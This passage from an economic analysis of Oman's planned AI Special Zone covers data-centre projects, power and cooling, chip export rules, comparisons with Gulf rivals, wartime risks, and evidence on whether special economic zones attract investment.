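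The British government expects the first phase to cost more than £1 billion. Ward (2026) reports in *Oman and UK Outline Salalah AI Center Plan* that the government's announcement forecast more than 100 skilled jobs in Britain but gave no construction schedule or estimate of jobs in Oman. At Mubbadrah's cost per megawatt, $1.3 billion would buy about 170 megawatts of capacity. This estimate is rough because Yamna's figure may include chips or a power supply that Mubbadrah's leaves out.

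Oman and Britain then signed an agreement for the project, according to Oman Observer's *Oman, UK seal deal for £1bn AI data centre in Salalah* (2026). In November, Oman Observer's *IFC backs Yamna’s $1.3 bn AI data centre in Oman* (2026) reported that the IFC was backing the project. This IFC is presumably the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, rather than Oman's new financial centre, which has the same initials. Its support could help Yamna raise money. Yamna does not appear to have announced a start of construction, so the project is probably still being planned.

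### Other planned data centres

Investors announced several other projects in 2026:

| Project | Planned capacity | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mubbadrah, Salalah | Up to 400 megawatts | Developer considering a new partnership |
| O-Green, a state-backed energy company | 200 megawatts by 2028 | Company target |
| Italian, Omani and Emirati group | About 150 megawatts | Joint development agreement |
| Khazaen Economic City, Barka | 45 megawatts | Planned |

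The first entry comes partly from Prabhu's *New partnership eyed for $3 bn Salalah AI data park* (2026), and the second from Prabhu's *O-Green targets 200 MW of AI-ready data centre capacity by 2028* (2026). For the third, TradeArabia's *Italy, Oman sign 150 MW green data centre project* gives the capacity, and Muscat Daily's *Five firms sign deal to develop green data centre in Oman* (2026) names the companies behind it.

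The campus at Khazaen may matter most to the AI zone. *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen* (Prabhu, 2026) places it in Barka, the closest of the triangle's three sites to Seeb. Although it is the smallest campus, it would have several times the capacity that Afouq's budget is likely to buy.

For most tenants, distance would not be a serious problem. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel by fibre from Muscat to Salalah and back, while a large model often takes much longer to answer. A start-up in Seeb could therefore use Yamna's computers almost as easily as computers next door. Location would matter more to tenants such as a robotics laboratory that needs an immediate response, or a company whose customer insists that the computers be in a particular building.

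### Electricity

The projects in the table add up to 795 megawatts, if none of them overlap. Oman's grid must already add nearly 4,700 megawatts of peak capacity by 2031, according to *Five D's That Make Digital Oman Investable*, an opinion column in the Oman Observer. The data centres' demand would equal about 17 per cent of that increase, not counting power for cooling. If the Digital Triangle reached 1 gigawatt at each site, its demand would equal almost two-thirds of the increase. Some developers may build their own power supply, so the grid might not have to meet all of this demand.

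Natural gas still generates most of Oman's electricity. The government wants renewables to reach 30 per cent by 2030, which will require about 7.5 gigawatts of new clean capacity, according to the column. Wind and solar could attract customers who want low-carbon computing. But data centres run all night, so those that rely on solar power also need batteries or another source.

O-Green has more than 2.3 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in its project portfolio, according to SaudiGulf Projects' *O-Green Achieves Financial Close for Oman’s Largest Industrial Solar Project in Sohar* (2026). That could supply 200 megawatts of computers for about eleven hours, but O-Green also needs the batteries for other customers.

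Electricity prices are harder to compare, because large businesses in Oman pay more when demand is high, and a big data centre may negotiate its own terms. A price difference of one US cent per kilowatt-hour costs a data centre that uses 10 megawatts about $880,000 a year. That is more than the $780,000 in yearly income tax that a company with a profit of RO 2 million would save in the zone.

For a company that buys its own chips, electricity costs much less than the chips do. A $40,000 chip that lasts five years costs $8,000 a year, while its electricity, including cooling, would cost about $1,200 a year at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ahmad Khalafallah, the chief information officer of Egyptian International Motors, told Computer Weekly's *Can Oman become the Gulf’s third AI infrastructure hub?* that "it's all about energy cost", which is an exaggeration for such a company.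 Electricity matters much more to a data-centre owner whose customers bring their own servers.

A secure grid connection may matter more than the lowest electricity price, because expensive chips generate no revenue without power. The zone's published plans do not include a figure for its electricity supply.

### Cooling

Data centres are difficult to cool in Muscat because the summer air is often humid as well as hot, with temperatures above 40 degrees. Data centres in cool climates can use outside air for cooling during much of the year, and those in hot, dry climates can cool the air by evaporating water. Evaporation works poorly in humid air, however, and uses a lot of water. Muscat has little rain and gets most of its water by removing salt from seawater, which takes energy.

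A data centre in Seeb would therefore probably depend on electric chillers, which use the most power on summer afternoons, when the rest of Muscat is also running its air conditioning. If cooling and other equipment added 40 per cent to the power used by the computers, a data centre with 3 megawatts of computers would need 4.2 megawatts from the grid. At 20 per cent, which is more typical of a good site in a cool country, it would need 3.6 megawatts.

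Newer AI servers reduce the problem because liquid carries the heat directly away from the chips. The liquid can cool them even when it is fairly warm, so the chillers have less work. Salalah has an advantage over Muscat because its summer monsoon brings cloud and lower temperatures, although the air is very humid. Its climate and wind may help explain why the two most expensive projects are there.

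### Existing data centres and cables

Oman already has several data centres, but most serve ordinary business computing. The American company Equinix has one in Muscat, called MC1. It planned a second in Salalah with the telephone company Omantel, to connect networks across Asia, Europe and Africa, according to World Construction Network.

Ooredoo, another telephone company, launched a data centre and cable landing station in Salalah in August 2025. The data centre opened with space for 125 racks (cabinets of servers) and will grow to 500, according to Varma's *Ooredoo launches Salalah data centre to strengthen Oman’s role*. Ordinary racks use perhaps 8 kilowatts each, so 125 of them would need 1 megawatt. A rack of the latest AI chips can use more than 120 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt would run only about eight.

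Oman Data Park, a local cloud company, and the American software company Oracle have opened a second cloud site in Ibri, in the interior, that can take over if the first one fails, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Oman Data Park Launches OCI Secondary Dedicated Region in Ibri*. The backup is useful for government bodies and companies that must keep their data in Oman. Oman Data Park is also adding solar power, starting with 1.4 megawatts of capacity, according to w.media's *Oman Data Park announces launch of clean energy plant to power DCs* (2025). That would supply only about 0.3 megawatts on average, because the sun does not always shine.

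The number of servers in a data centre can be a misleading measure of its AI capacity. Green Data City, a cryptocurrency-mining company, leased land in Sohar for a centre with 20,000 servers, according to Zawya's *Oman’s Sohar secures $210mln investment for server farm*. Any machines there built for mining bitcoin would be useless for AI, because they can do only one kind of calculation.

Oman is stronger in network connections. Computer Weekly reported that the country has one of the highest concentrations of submarine cable landings in the Middle East. These cables carry internet traffic to Asia, Africa and Europe, and most of them land outside the Strait of Hormuz. They would help a company in the zone sell AI services abroad, but they would also help it use computers abroad, so they do not by themselves give companies a reason to build data centres in Oman.

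### US export rules for AI chips

American companies design most of the best AI chips, so data centres in Oman also depend on US export rules. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to a group of countries that includes Oman. The requirement is based on performance, so it covers the powerful chips in large AI data centres but exempts many less capable ones.

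In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a broader system that would have limited chip exports to most countries, including Oman. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind this system. That left the 2023 requirement for Oman in place. The rules have changed often, so a company ordering chips in late 2026 should confirm the current terms with its supplier.

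The United States has announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that cover access to chips. Oman does not appear to have a similar agreement, and the reports on the Digital Triangle agreement and on Britain's plans with Yamna do not mention an export licence. This adds a risk to any schedule, though it does not mean that Washington would refuse a licence.

A start-up in the zone would rarely have to apply for a licence itself, because its cloud company or chip supplier would normally apply. The start-up could also rent chips in another country over the internet, generally without needing a licence to bring chips into Oman. But if it sent personal data to those chips, it would have to follow Oman's rules on transferring such data abroad.

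### What a tenant could use today

A company with an office in Muscat can already rent ordinary cloud computing inside Oman, put its own servers in a commercial data centre, or rent AI chips abroad. None of these requires being in the AI Special Zone. Large amounts of AI computing are harder to find inside Oman. Computer Weekly described the country's national AI chips and high-performance computing as planned, and existing data centres have not announced a large supply of the latest chips.

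A start-up that uses a foreign model for marketing or software could manage well with what is available now. The medical company from the earlier example would have more difficulty because it would want to keep patients' records in Oman while training its model. It could buy an eight-chip server for about $320,000 and keep it in a Muscat data centre, if the supplier could export the chips and the data centre could cool them.

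The zone's own data centre is unlikely to open before 2028, and Afouq may leave it for a later phase. O-Green's 200 megawatts could be ready around 2028 if the company meets its target. Until then, Afouq and the ministry could help tenants by renting chips in bulk and offering start-ups a share at a lower price.

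## How does Oman's offer compare with those of its Gulf neighbours?

In December 2026, a start-up could open an office in Dubai but not in the AI Special Zone, which had no buildings yet. A company that needed thousands of AI chips would look first to Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia. Oman's clearest advantage is tax, at least for companies that make a profit. Its supporters also describe it as cheap, well connected and politically neutral. The claim of neutrality has become harder to judge since February, because Iranian drones have hit two Omani ports.

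### The alternatives

The Dubai AI Campus most resembles what Afouq plans in Seeb. It is in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial laws and English-language courts. A planned new building will cover 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres) and be equipped for AI chips, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai AI Campus to build new 100,000-sq-ft facility in DIFC*. In October, Dubai's crown prince approved targets of 1,000 companies and 5,000 jobs, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan approves targets for Dubai's AI campus to attract 1,000 firms* (2026). The targets average five jobs per company, so Dubai evidently expects most of the companies to be small. If all 1,000 moved into the new building, each would have about nine square metres, so many will presumably share desks or work elsewhere.

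Abu Dhabi's project is very different. It is a group of huge data centres called the UAE–US AI Campus. The plan in May 2025 was for 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). That first data centre, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion, more than 100 times what Afouq expects the whole AI Special Zone to attract. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

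Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that the developers expected to finish the first 200 megawatts in that quarter. They were slightly late; Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the two buildings were complete.

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, according to Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) put its longer-term plans at more than 6 gigawatts. In September Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, so it still has to raise much of the money.

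The Saudi government has also proposed a Global AI Hub Law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that it would allow "data embassies", which are data centres in Saudi Arabia that hold a foreign organisation's data under a foreign country's law. The regulator published the draft in April 2025, but the government had not enacted it when CMS last updated its *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) did not include it among the new policies and drafts it named in July.

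The table compares the terms for a foreign AI company.

| | AI Special Zone | Dubai AI Campus | Abu Dhabi campus | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profit | None for 10 years, renewable up to 30 | None on qualifying income, otherwise 9 per cent | Usually 9 per cent for a company based in the Emirates | 20 per cent on foreign owners' share, with lower rates in some zones |
| Full foreign ownership | Yes | Yes | Not relevant to customers who only rent computing | Yes, in most activities |
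| Special AI or data rules | None | Own data protection law, with rules for AI | US conditions on access to chips | Data embassies proposed |
| Computing capacity | None yet | New building planned | Buildings finished for 200 megawatts, 5 gigawatts planned | 1.9 gigawatts planned by 2030 |
| Open for business | No | Yes | First phase built | Humain yes, data embassies no |

### What would change a company's choice?

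For a profitable mid-sized company, the zone's tax terms are better than Dubai's. A company in a Dubai free zone pays no tax on "qualifying" income, which can include income from software it developed itself but generally excludes consulting for ordinary customers. If the company in the earlier example, with RO 2 million in profit and RO 8 million in costs, had to pay the 9 per cent rate, it would owe about RO 180,000 a year in Dubai and nothing in Seeb. That saving is 2.25 per cent of its costs, so slightly higher salaries or internet bills in Muscat could cancel it.

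Start-ups without profits would save no tax in Oman or the United Arab Emirates. The largest multinationals would also see little difference between the two, because both have a 15 per cent top-up tax.

Saudi Arabia's standard tax rate is higher, but its government is a very large customer. Since 2024, Saudi public bodies have generally avoided contracts with foreign companies whose regional headquarters are in another country. A company that wants to sell AI systems to Saudi ministries might therefore have to put its regional headquarters in Riyadh, whatever Oman offers. Saudi Arabia also exempts qualifying headquarters from income tax for 30 years.

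Hiring rules could matter more than tax. Oman's general ban on hiring foreign software engineers may apply in the zone, and the Emirates have no such ban. Oman is also due to become the first of the six Gulf monarchies to tax personal income, in January 2028, probably before any office in Seeb opens. The rate is 5 per cent on yearly earnings above RO 42,000, so an engineer on RO 60,000 would pay RO 900 a year, which would rarely decide where someone works.

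The data rules also differ. In the DIFC, a company can sometimes process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, whereas Omani law has no such general exception. But since 2023 the DIFC has also imposed specific duties on companies whose AI systems process personal data. A start-up might still prefer the DIFC's rules because they resemble European law and would be familiar to its customers' lawyers.

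Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies could suit the medical company from the earlier example, which wanted to analyse scans from foreign clinics. The clinics might be more willing to send their scans if their own country's law still applied to the scans in the data centre. The proposal would not help the company use Omani patients' records, and it has no effect until the Saudi government enacts it.

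At 2 kilowatts per chip, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could run about 100,000 chips, while Afouq's budget might support a data centre with 1,500. Abu Dhabi is therefore a rival for data-centre investors, but it could also supply start-ups, because a company in Seeb might be able to rent some of those chips over the internet.

Companies that work for the Omani government have the best reason to choose Oman, though not necessarily the zone.

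### The case for Oman

Ali Al Shidhani, the ministry's under-secretary, told Computer Weekly that Oman's offer "extends beyond traditional investment incentives", and named digital sovereignty and connectivity among its strengths. The country already has Mueen, a national AI model for government use. Oman's officials don't claim they can match their neighbours' spending. Kamel Al-Tawil, who runs Equinix in the region, described Oman as "complementing rather than competing directly" with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Equinix has a data centre in Muscat and would benefit if customers accepted that view.

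The argument about cables is the best supported, since most of them reach Oman outside the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that leads into the Gulf. Oman is also close to South Asia. Soliman puts the delay between the Gulf and users there at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States. But the Emirates and Saudi Arabia share this advantage, and many cables from Oman to Europe still pass through the Red Sea, where cable cuts slowed internet traffic in September 2025.

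Ships can also reach Oman's ports at Sohar, Duqm and Salalah without entering the Strait of Hormuz, so a data-centre builder could import generators and transformers even when the strait is closed. The ports matter less for AI servers, which often travel by air. The Emirates have a port outside the strait too, at Fujairah, and Saudi Arabia has several on the Red Sea.

There is less evidence that Oman is cheaper. Office rents are probably lower in Muscat than in central Dubai, which would help a start-up. But Afouq has not published rents, so a company cannot yet compare the cost of an office in Seeb with one in the DIFC. Officials describe energy as "competitive" but have not given a price.

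Some support for the zone is based mainly on its promise. Diadkov (2026), in *Oman's AI Zone can become the execution layer for the next economy*, praised Oman's thinking as practical and forward-looking. That reasonably describes a plan to help companies use AI, but those companies would also need customers and staff.

### The case against

Oman has about 22 companies that specialise in AI, according to Computer Weekly, while Dubai aims to have 1,000 on one campus. Dubai's figure is only a target, and the two counts may use different definitions, but the gap is still large enough to matter. A founder in Dubai can more easily find an experienced engineer, a first customer or an investor who has funded a similar company.

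International rankings also put Oman well behind. Dubai was fourth and Abu Dhabi eighth in Counterpoint Research's 2025 index of AI cities, while Muscat was outside the top 100. Ahmad Shehab, an analyst at Counterpoint, told Computer Weekly that Oman's plans would probably strengthen its own economy but were unlikely to make it a regional hub "under the current parameters". Oman ranked 66th in Oxford Insights' index of government AI readiness, Middle East AI News reported. Soliman's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group study that placed Oman one level below Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, alongside Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. The gap is smaller than the city ranking suggests, but the study measured countries' readiness, not the size of their AI industries.

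Capital is also scarcer in Oman. Middle East AI News described a $750,000 investment in the start-up Sampo AI as Oman's largest "pre-seed" round, the first money a company raises from investors. The Emirati fund MGX is a $100 billion AI infrastructure investor, but it would not normally fund a three-person start-up, so the small size of Oman's early funding rounds is the more relevant problem for one in Seeb.

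Oman's home market is also small, with a little over 5 million people compared with about 35 million in Saudi Arabia. A company that sells software worldwide can ignore this, but one that sells Arabic-language services to hospitals or banks would soon need customers in other countries.

Oman's training programmes could reduce the shortage of specialists. The national AI programme has trained more than 1,300 people, although short courses do not produce senior researchers. The planned AI university would help more, but its first graduates are years away.

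### The war's effect on the Gulf

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March it damaged two data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Banking and payment services failed, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The cloud services had not fully recovered by September. On 21 July, Iran said it had targeted AWS in Bahrain again, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026).

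Data centres are large, fixed targets, and cloud companies need them to work almost all the time. Soliman argues that the Gulf can defend them. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 95 per cent had failed to hit anything, but the rest still made 403 impacts.

The Emirates appear to have reached a similar conclusion. They will probably build data centres in several parts of the country, some of them underground, instead of one giant campus near Abu Dhabi, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). G42 said work was going as planned. Power also constrains the project, because the full campus could need the equivalent of up to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

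Shipping suffered more than the cables. About 120 ships a day crossed the Strait of Hormuz before the war. After a ceasefire in June, 25 crossed on the busiest day in two months, according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). The ceasefire broke down in July and tanker traffic fell sharply, according to Nurmamat's *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures* (2026). Traffic had not returned to normal by mid-November. CSIS considers the cables in the strait and the Red Sea vulnerable but mentions no wartime damage to them.

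Nearly three months into the war, The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that companies were pausing decisions on AI projects in the Gulf. However, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and Humain said it was on schedule.

### Attacks on Oman

Drones struck Oman during the war despite its neutrality. Two hit Duqm on 1 March, injuring a worker. Two days later another hit a fuel tank there and one crashed near Salalah's port, according to Argus Media's *Omani ports struck in latest Gulf attacks* (2026). The New Arab's *Oman works to contain fire at Salalah port after drones strike* (2026) reports that drones set fuel tanks at Salalah on fire on 11 March. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, reports that a further attack on the port on 28 March injured a worker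 and damaged a crane.

These attacks matter for AI because Duqm is one of the three Digital Triangle sites, and investors plan to build Oman's two most expensive data centres in Salalah. American forces use both ports, which may explain why Iran attacked them. A data centre several kilometres inland would be a separate target from the port, but it would depend on the same city for fuel, equipment and staff.

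Investors have kept signing agreements in both Duqm and Salalah. *Global investors commit $7.5bn to Duqm projects across key sectors* (Gulam, 2026) reports that Duqm secured commitments of more than $7.5 billion in June. Yamna announced its Salalah data centre in October. Neither fact shows that investors consider Oman safe, because they can sign now and decide later whether to spend the money.

### Is Oman a safer location?

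The war has weakened Oman's claim to be a safe location, but it has probably made Oman more attractive relative to the Emirates and Bahrain. Oman is now a stronger option for companies that must keep their computers in the Gulf, but those that can choose any country have more reason to look outside the region.

The best evidence in Oman's favour is that none of the 29 technology sites Iran published as targets was there. According to CSIS, they were in Bahrain, the Emirates, Qatar and Israel. CSIS also argues that Iran attacked the Emirates most fiercely because they had the closest ties to Israel, and treated more cautious Gulf states less harshly. Oman has gone further than those states by mediating throughout the war. In August the United States seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the Strait of Hormuz together, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary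 US looks on* (2026). In November Tehran confirmed a temporary deal on navigation there, according to Hilotin's *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'* (2026).

A less flattering explanation for Oman's absence from the list is that it had few large American data centres to attack. If the AI Special Zone attracted Microsoft and IBM, Oman would be hosting the kind of company that Iran has threatened elsewhere. The risk depends on a data centre's customers as well as its owner. CSIS says that AWS was processing targeting data for the American military on the same infrastructure that served Gulf banks, so a tenant in Oman would want to know who else was using its data centre.

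Oman may also have to choose between staying neutral and getting the advanced chips its data centres need to be useful. The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for such chips. Oman has no comparable agreement, and closer cooperation with Iran could make one harder to negotiate.

Oman could still become a place for backup copies of data. After the attacks, investors and analysts expected businesses to spread their data across more locations, with Europe likely to gain, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). A data centre in Oman is close enough to Dubai to take over quickly if one there fails, but both could fail at once in a regional war. A bank in Dubai might therefore keep one copy in Muscat and another in Europe. The work would go mainly to Oman's larger data centres, not to the zone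 in Seeb.

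## Do special economic zones bring the investment they promise?

Some special economic zones attract a lot of investment, but most grow no faster than the country around them, and tax exemptions seem to have little to do with which ones succeed. Oman's zones have drawn large factories and energy projects. The closest precedent for the AI Special Zone is a technology park in the same governorate, which reported 40 per cent fewer workers at the end of 2025 than in mid-2023.

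### How zones work and how they fail

A zone lowers companies' costs, usually with tax relief and ready-built roads and power, and saves them time if one office issues all their permits. The larger benefit should come later, once similar companies have gathered there. They can then share suppliers, recruit from the same pool of workers and learn from one another, for example when an experienced engineer moves from one AI company to another.

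UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of its 2019 report on world investment, describes several ways zones can fail to bring new investment. Companies may accept tax relief for projects they would have carried out anyway. Others move in from elsewhere in the country, so the government loses tax revenue and the country gains no jobs. Some zones never fill, and in countries that adopted the idea late, many stayed undeveloped for decades.

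An empty zone may be the cheapest of these failures for Oman. The government has announced no public funding for the site in Seeb, and it would give up no tax revenue if no companies came. Its main loss would be the chance to use the land for something else.

UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies and asked national investment agencies how well the zones worked. Of 120 agencies, 47 per cent said zones had significantly boosted foreign investment, while 30 per cent said zones had not attracted significantly more of it. At least 15 per cent said most of the foreign investors would have come anyway. In another survey of 114 respondents, more than a third described their zones as under-used or largely vacant.

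These answers are opinions from agencies whose job is to promote investment, so the true record may be worse. They are also a weak guide to how a technology zone will perform, because only 5 per cent of the world's zones focus on innovation.

### Zone growth seen from space

Few zones publish comparable accounts, so the World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) estimated zones' growth from satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase with economic activity. Of the 346 zones it studied in 22 countries, 163 became more than 5 per cent brighter between 2007 and 2012, 150 changed little and 33 became dimmer. Only 65 clearly outgrew their own country, and the average zone grew at about 98 per cent of the national rate.

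Larger zones did better. Zones with a high-technology focus grew 3 to 5 percentage points less than others over the five years, although the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Corporate tax breaks mattered little overall, but in one version their link with growth was more favourable in richer countries, which is encouraging for Oman.

The study covers only zones of 50 to 1,000 hectares, and the AI Special Zone, at 10.4 hectares, is about a fifth of the minimum size. Night lights would also be a poor measure of its progress, because a software company can double its sales without using more lighting. The sample left out zones that never became active, so the results probably overstate how well zones perform in general. The finding on tax breaks is the most useful for Seeb, because Oman offers similar ones there.

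Areas around the zones also gained, but the effect fell sharply beyond 20 kilometres and had almost vanished at 50. If the same pattern held for a technology zone, most of the benefit would stay in greater Muscat.

### Evidence from China, India and Laos

A zone may grow quickly only because the government chose a promising place for it. Chinese cities received zones in several waves, so economists can get around this problem by comparing cities that already had one with similar cities that were still waiting. Research on China has found a strong positive effect on foreign investment, including entirely new projects, according to UNCTAD. The zones did not seem to displace domestic investment.

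That result applies only partly to Seeb. China opened its first zones when most of its economy was closed to foreign companies, so the zones offered investors something they could not get elsewhere in the country. Oman already allows full foreign ownership in most industries. The original Chinese zones were also as large as provinces and had room for whole supply chains.

In Laos, satellite data for 148 districts from 1992 to 2021 also point to a gain in the districts that hosted zones. The gain was larger after 2010, around the time the government set up agencies to run the zones.

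Hyun and Ravi (2019), whose work UNCTAD summarises, found that India's zones brought lasting benefits well beyond their boundaries, but that high-wage workers gained most and low-wage workers gained little. An AI zone would probably also favour high-wage workers, because it would employ mainly graduates.

### Technology parks

The AI Special Zone is legally a special economic zone, but most of its planned buildings would suit a technology park, and few places in the world are both. Technology parks usually have links to a university and help young companies turn research into products, while most high-technology zones concentrate on manufacturing.

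The European Union had 366 such parks in 2013, with about 750,000 workers in 28 million square metres of buildings, or about 37 square metres per worker. If Afouq built 52,000 square metres of floor space, equal to half the area of its site, and filled it at the same density, about 1,400 people would work there. Public money paid for about 40 per cent of the capital investment in the European parks between 2000 and 2012.

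Such totals do not show how many of the jobs would exist without the parks. Economists try to estimate this by comparing companies inside a park with similar ones outside it, with mixed results. The comparison is difficult because parks often select the most promising applicants.

China's 156 high-technology zones produced 11.5 per cent of its GDP in 2017, and their companies held 46 per cent of the patents granted to businesses. China built many of the zones in large cities that already had strong universities and industries, so these results cannot all be attributed to the zones. The zones' standard tax offer was less generous than Oman's. Companies paid no income tax for two years and then 15 per cent, which is Oman's ordinary rate.

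Six Russian technology zones are a more encouraging comparison for Seeb. By early 2018 they had 374 companies and over 14,000 jobs, which was more jobs than the country's industrial zones had created. But only 39 of the companies were foreign, and four of the six zones were in or around Moscow and St Petersburg, where companies had far more engineers to recruit from than Muscat has.

### How much of Oman's committed investment is real?

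Committed investment in OPAZ's zones and industrial cities was RO 22.4 billion at the end of 2025, but OPAZ does not appear to publish how much of it companies have spent. OPAZ's *Total committed investment in economic, free, and industrial zones* (2026) reports 325 new agreements worth RO 1.4 billion, an increase of 6.8 per cent in the year. A few months earlier, OPAZ (2025) said the total had doubled in five years, but the rise it reported, from RO 14.12 billion to RO 22 billion, is 56 per cent.

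Some of the committed money will never arrive. Oman's industrial cities signed 300 leases in 2025 and cancelled 180, according to OPAZ. A tenant may cancel just to move to a larger plot, but with so many cancellations, it matters whether OPAZ removes abandoned projects from its total for committed investment.

Much of the investment is clearly real, however. Companies in the zones and industrial cities exported goods worth more than RO 4.5 billion in 2022, or 38 per cent of Oman's non-oil exports, according to OPAZ's former chairman, Al Sunaidy (2025), in *Speech of His Excellency Sheikh Dr. Ali bin Masoud*. They could not have exported these goods if their factories existed only in signed agreements. But some of them might have built the same factories without a zone, and the export figures cannot rule that out.

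About 85,000 people worked in the zones and industrial cities at the end of 2025. Of these, 30,780 were Omani, a share of 36 per cent, down from 37 per cent a year earlier. OPAZ reported that 4,467 Omanis found jobs there in 2025, above its target of 2,500. But more than 29,000 Omanis already worked there at the end of 2024, so the total rose by less than 1,800. If the figures are comparable, most of the recruits replaced Omanis who had left.

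Industry accounted for 97 per cent of the investment added in 2025, leaving about RO 40 million for commerce, services, logistics and technology combined. Afouq hopes to attract more than twice that amount, RO 106 million, to the AI Special Zone alone, although over several years. The zone would also need far more investment for its size than OPAZ's usual projects. Afouq's estimate works out at about RO 1,000 per square metre of land, compared with about RO 150 for the agreements that Arab News reported in October.

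Growth has since accelerated. In November, Shabiba reported that investment in the zones grew by 16.25 per cent in the first half of 2026. If that is the increase since December 2025, the total is now about RO 26 billion, and agreements signed on a single day at Duqm could account for most of the rise.

### Duqm

Duqm is Oman's largest test of whether special economic zones bring the investment they promise. Its committed investment was around RO 6 billion at the end of 2023 (OPAZ, 2024) and RO 6.3 billion a year later. In 2025, investors signed agreements there worth only RO 94 million. On 8 June 2026, OPAZ signed ten agreements and memoranda worth RO 2.9 billion (Oman Observer, 2026). Cooperation memoranda usually don't oblige anyone to spend money, so Duqm's total could rise by almost half before any building starts.

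Construction is a better measure, and it has been uneven. The first phase of a hydrogen and ammonia plant by the Indian company ACME went from 6 per cent complete at the end of 2024 to about 50 per cent a year later. Over the same year, a steel plant by another Indian group, Jindal, went from 22 per cent to about 27 per cent, though OPAZ has also given a figure of just over 30 per cent. The number of pupils in Duqm's schools rose by 47 per cent in three years, which suggests that families are moving there.

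Duqm's main attractions are a deep-water port and a great deal of land, neither of which matters to a software company. Its experience is more useful as a warning about investment statistics, because an AI zone with a few large tenants could also report an unusually large total of agreements one year and then wait years for the buildings.

### Knowledge Oasis Muscat

Oman opened Knowledge Oasis Muscat in the early 2000s. Like the AI zone, it is near the capital's airport. It aimed to support both technology start-ups and established companies, and its incubator offered subsidised offices and utilities, according to *Knowledge Oasis Muscat*, a profile by the International Association of Science Parks. Two colleges on the site had about 3,000 undergraduates.

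The park started well. Gulf News' *Oman to expand Knowledge Oasis Muscat* reported at the opening that tenants had taken almost all of the first 12,000 square metres. They included Siemens, Omantel and Gulf Air, which expected its reservations centre there to grow from 74 staff to as many as 300.

The recent figures are less encouraging. They come from Oman Observer's *Knowledge Oasis Muscat is home to more than 200 companies and institutions* (2023), Muscat Daily's *KOM attracts 27 new projects worth RO28mn in 2024* (2025) and Times of Oman's *Knowledge Oasis Muscat is home to over OMR8.5mn worth of projects* (2026).

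| | July 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative investment | RO 266 million | RO 312.5 million | RO 276.9 million |
| Tenants | More than 200 companies and institutions | More than 200 projects | More than 100 companies and institutions |
| Workers | 3,958 | 2,621 | 2,387 |
| Omani share of workers | 67 per cent | No figure | 70 per cent |

The park's managers may have changed whom they count, for example by leaving out the staff of government bodies, so the real fall in employment could be smaller. The cumulative investment total also fell by almost RO 36 million in 2025, even though the park gained new projects worth RO 8.5 million. A cumulative total should not shrink, so the managers may have removed projects that closed or never happened, which would be good practice but would mean the earlier total was too high.

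Projects worth RO 30.8 million were under way at the park in April 2026. More than half of that money was for an international school and a multi-storey car park with some offices. These may help to attract tenants, but they are not investments in technology.

At the park's present density of about 31 workers per hectare, the AI Special Zone would employ around 330 people. It would employ about 900 if the full RO 106 million arrived and each job took as much investment as in the park. Both figures are well below the 1,400 estimated from the European parks.

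Many of the AI zone's first tenants may also come from Knowledge Oasis, which already hosts data centres, cloud services and cybersecurity companies. A profitable software company there could save tax by moving a few kilometres to Seeb, and the government would lose revenue without gaining any jobs. The finance minister has to approve each exemption, so the government could prevent this.

Muscat already has spare space for technology companies. Tenants had rented 77 per cent of the space available at Knowledge Oasis by the end of 2025, and the remaining 113,500 square metres are more than the area of the AI Special Zone. Oman Observer's *Innovation Park Muscat to create 3,000 jobs in Oman* described plans for another such project in the capital, on a site of 540,000 square metres, with a first phase due to open in 2018.

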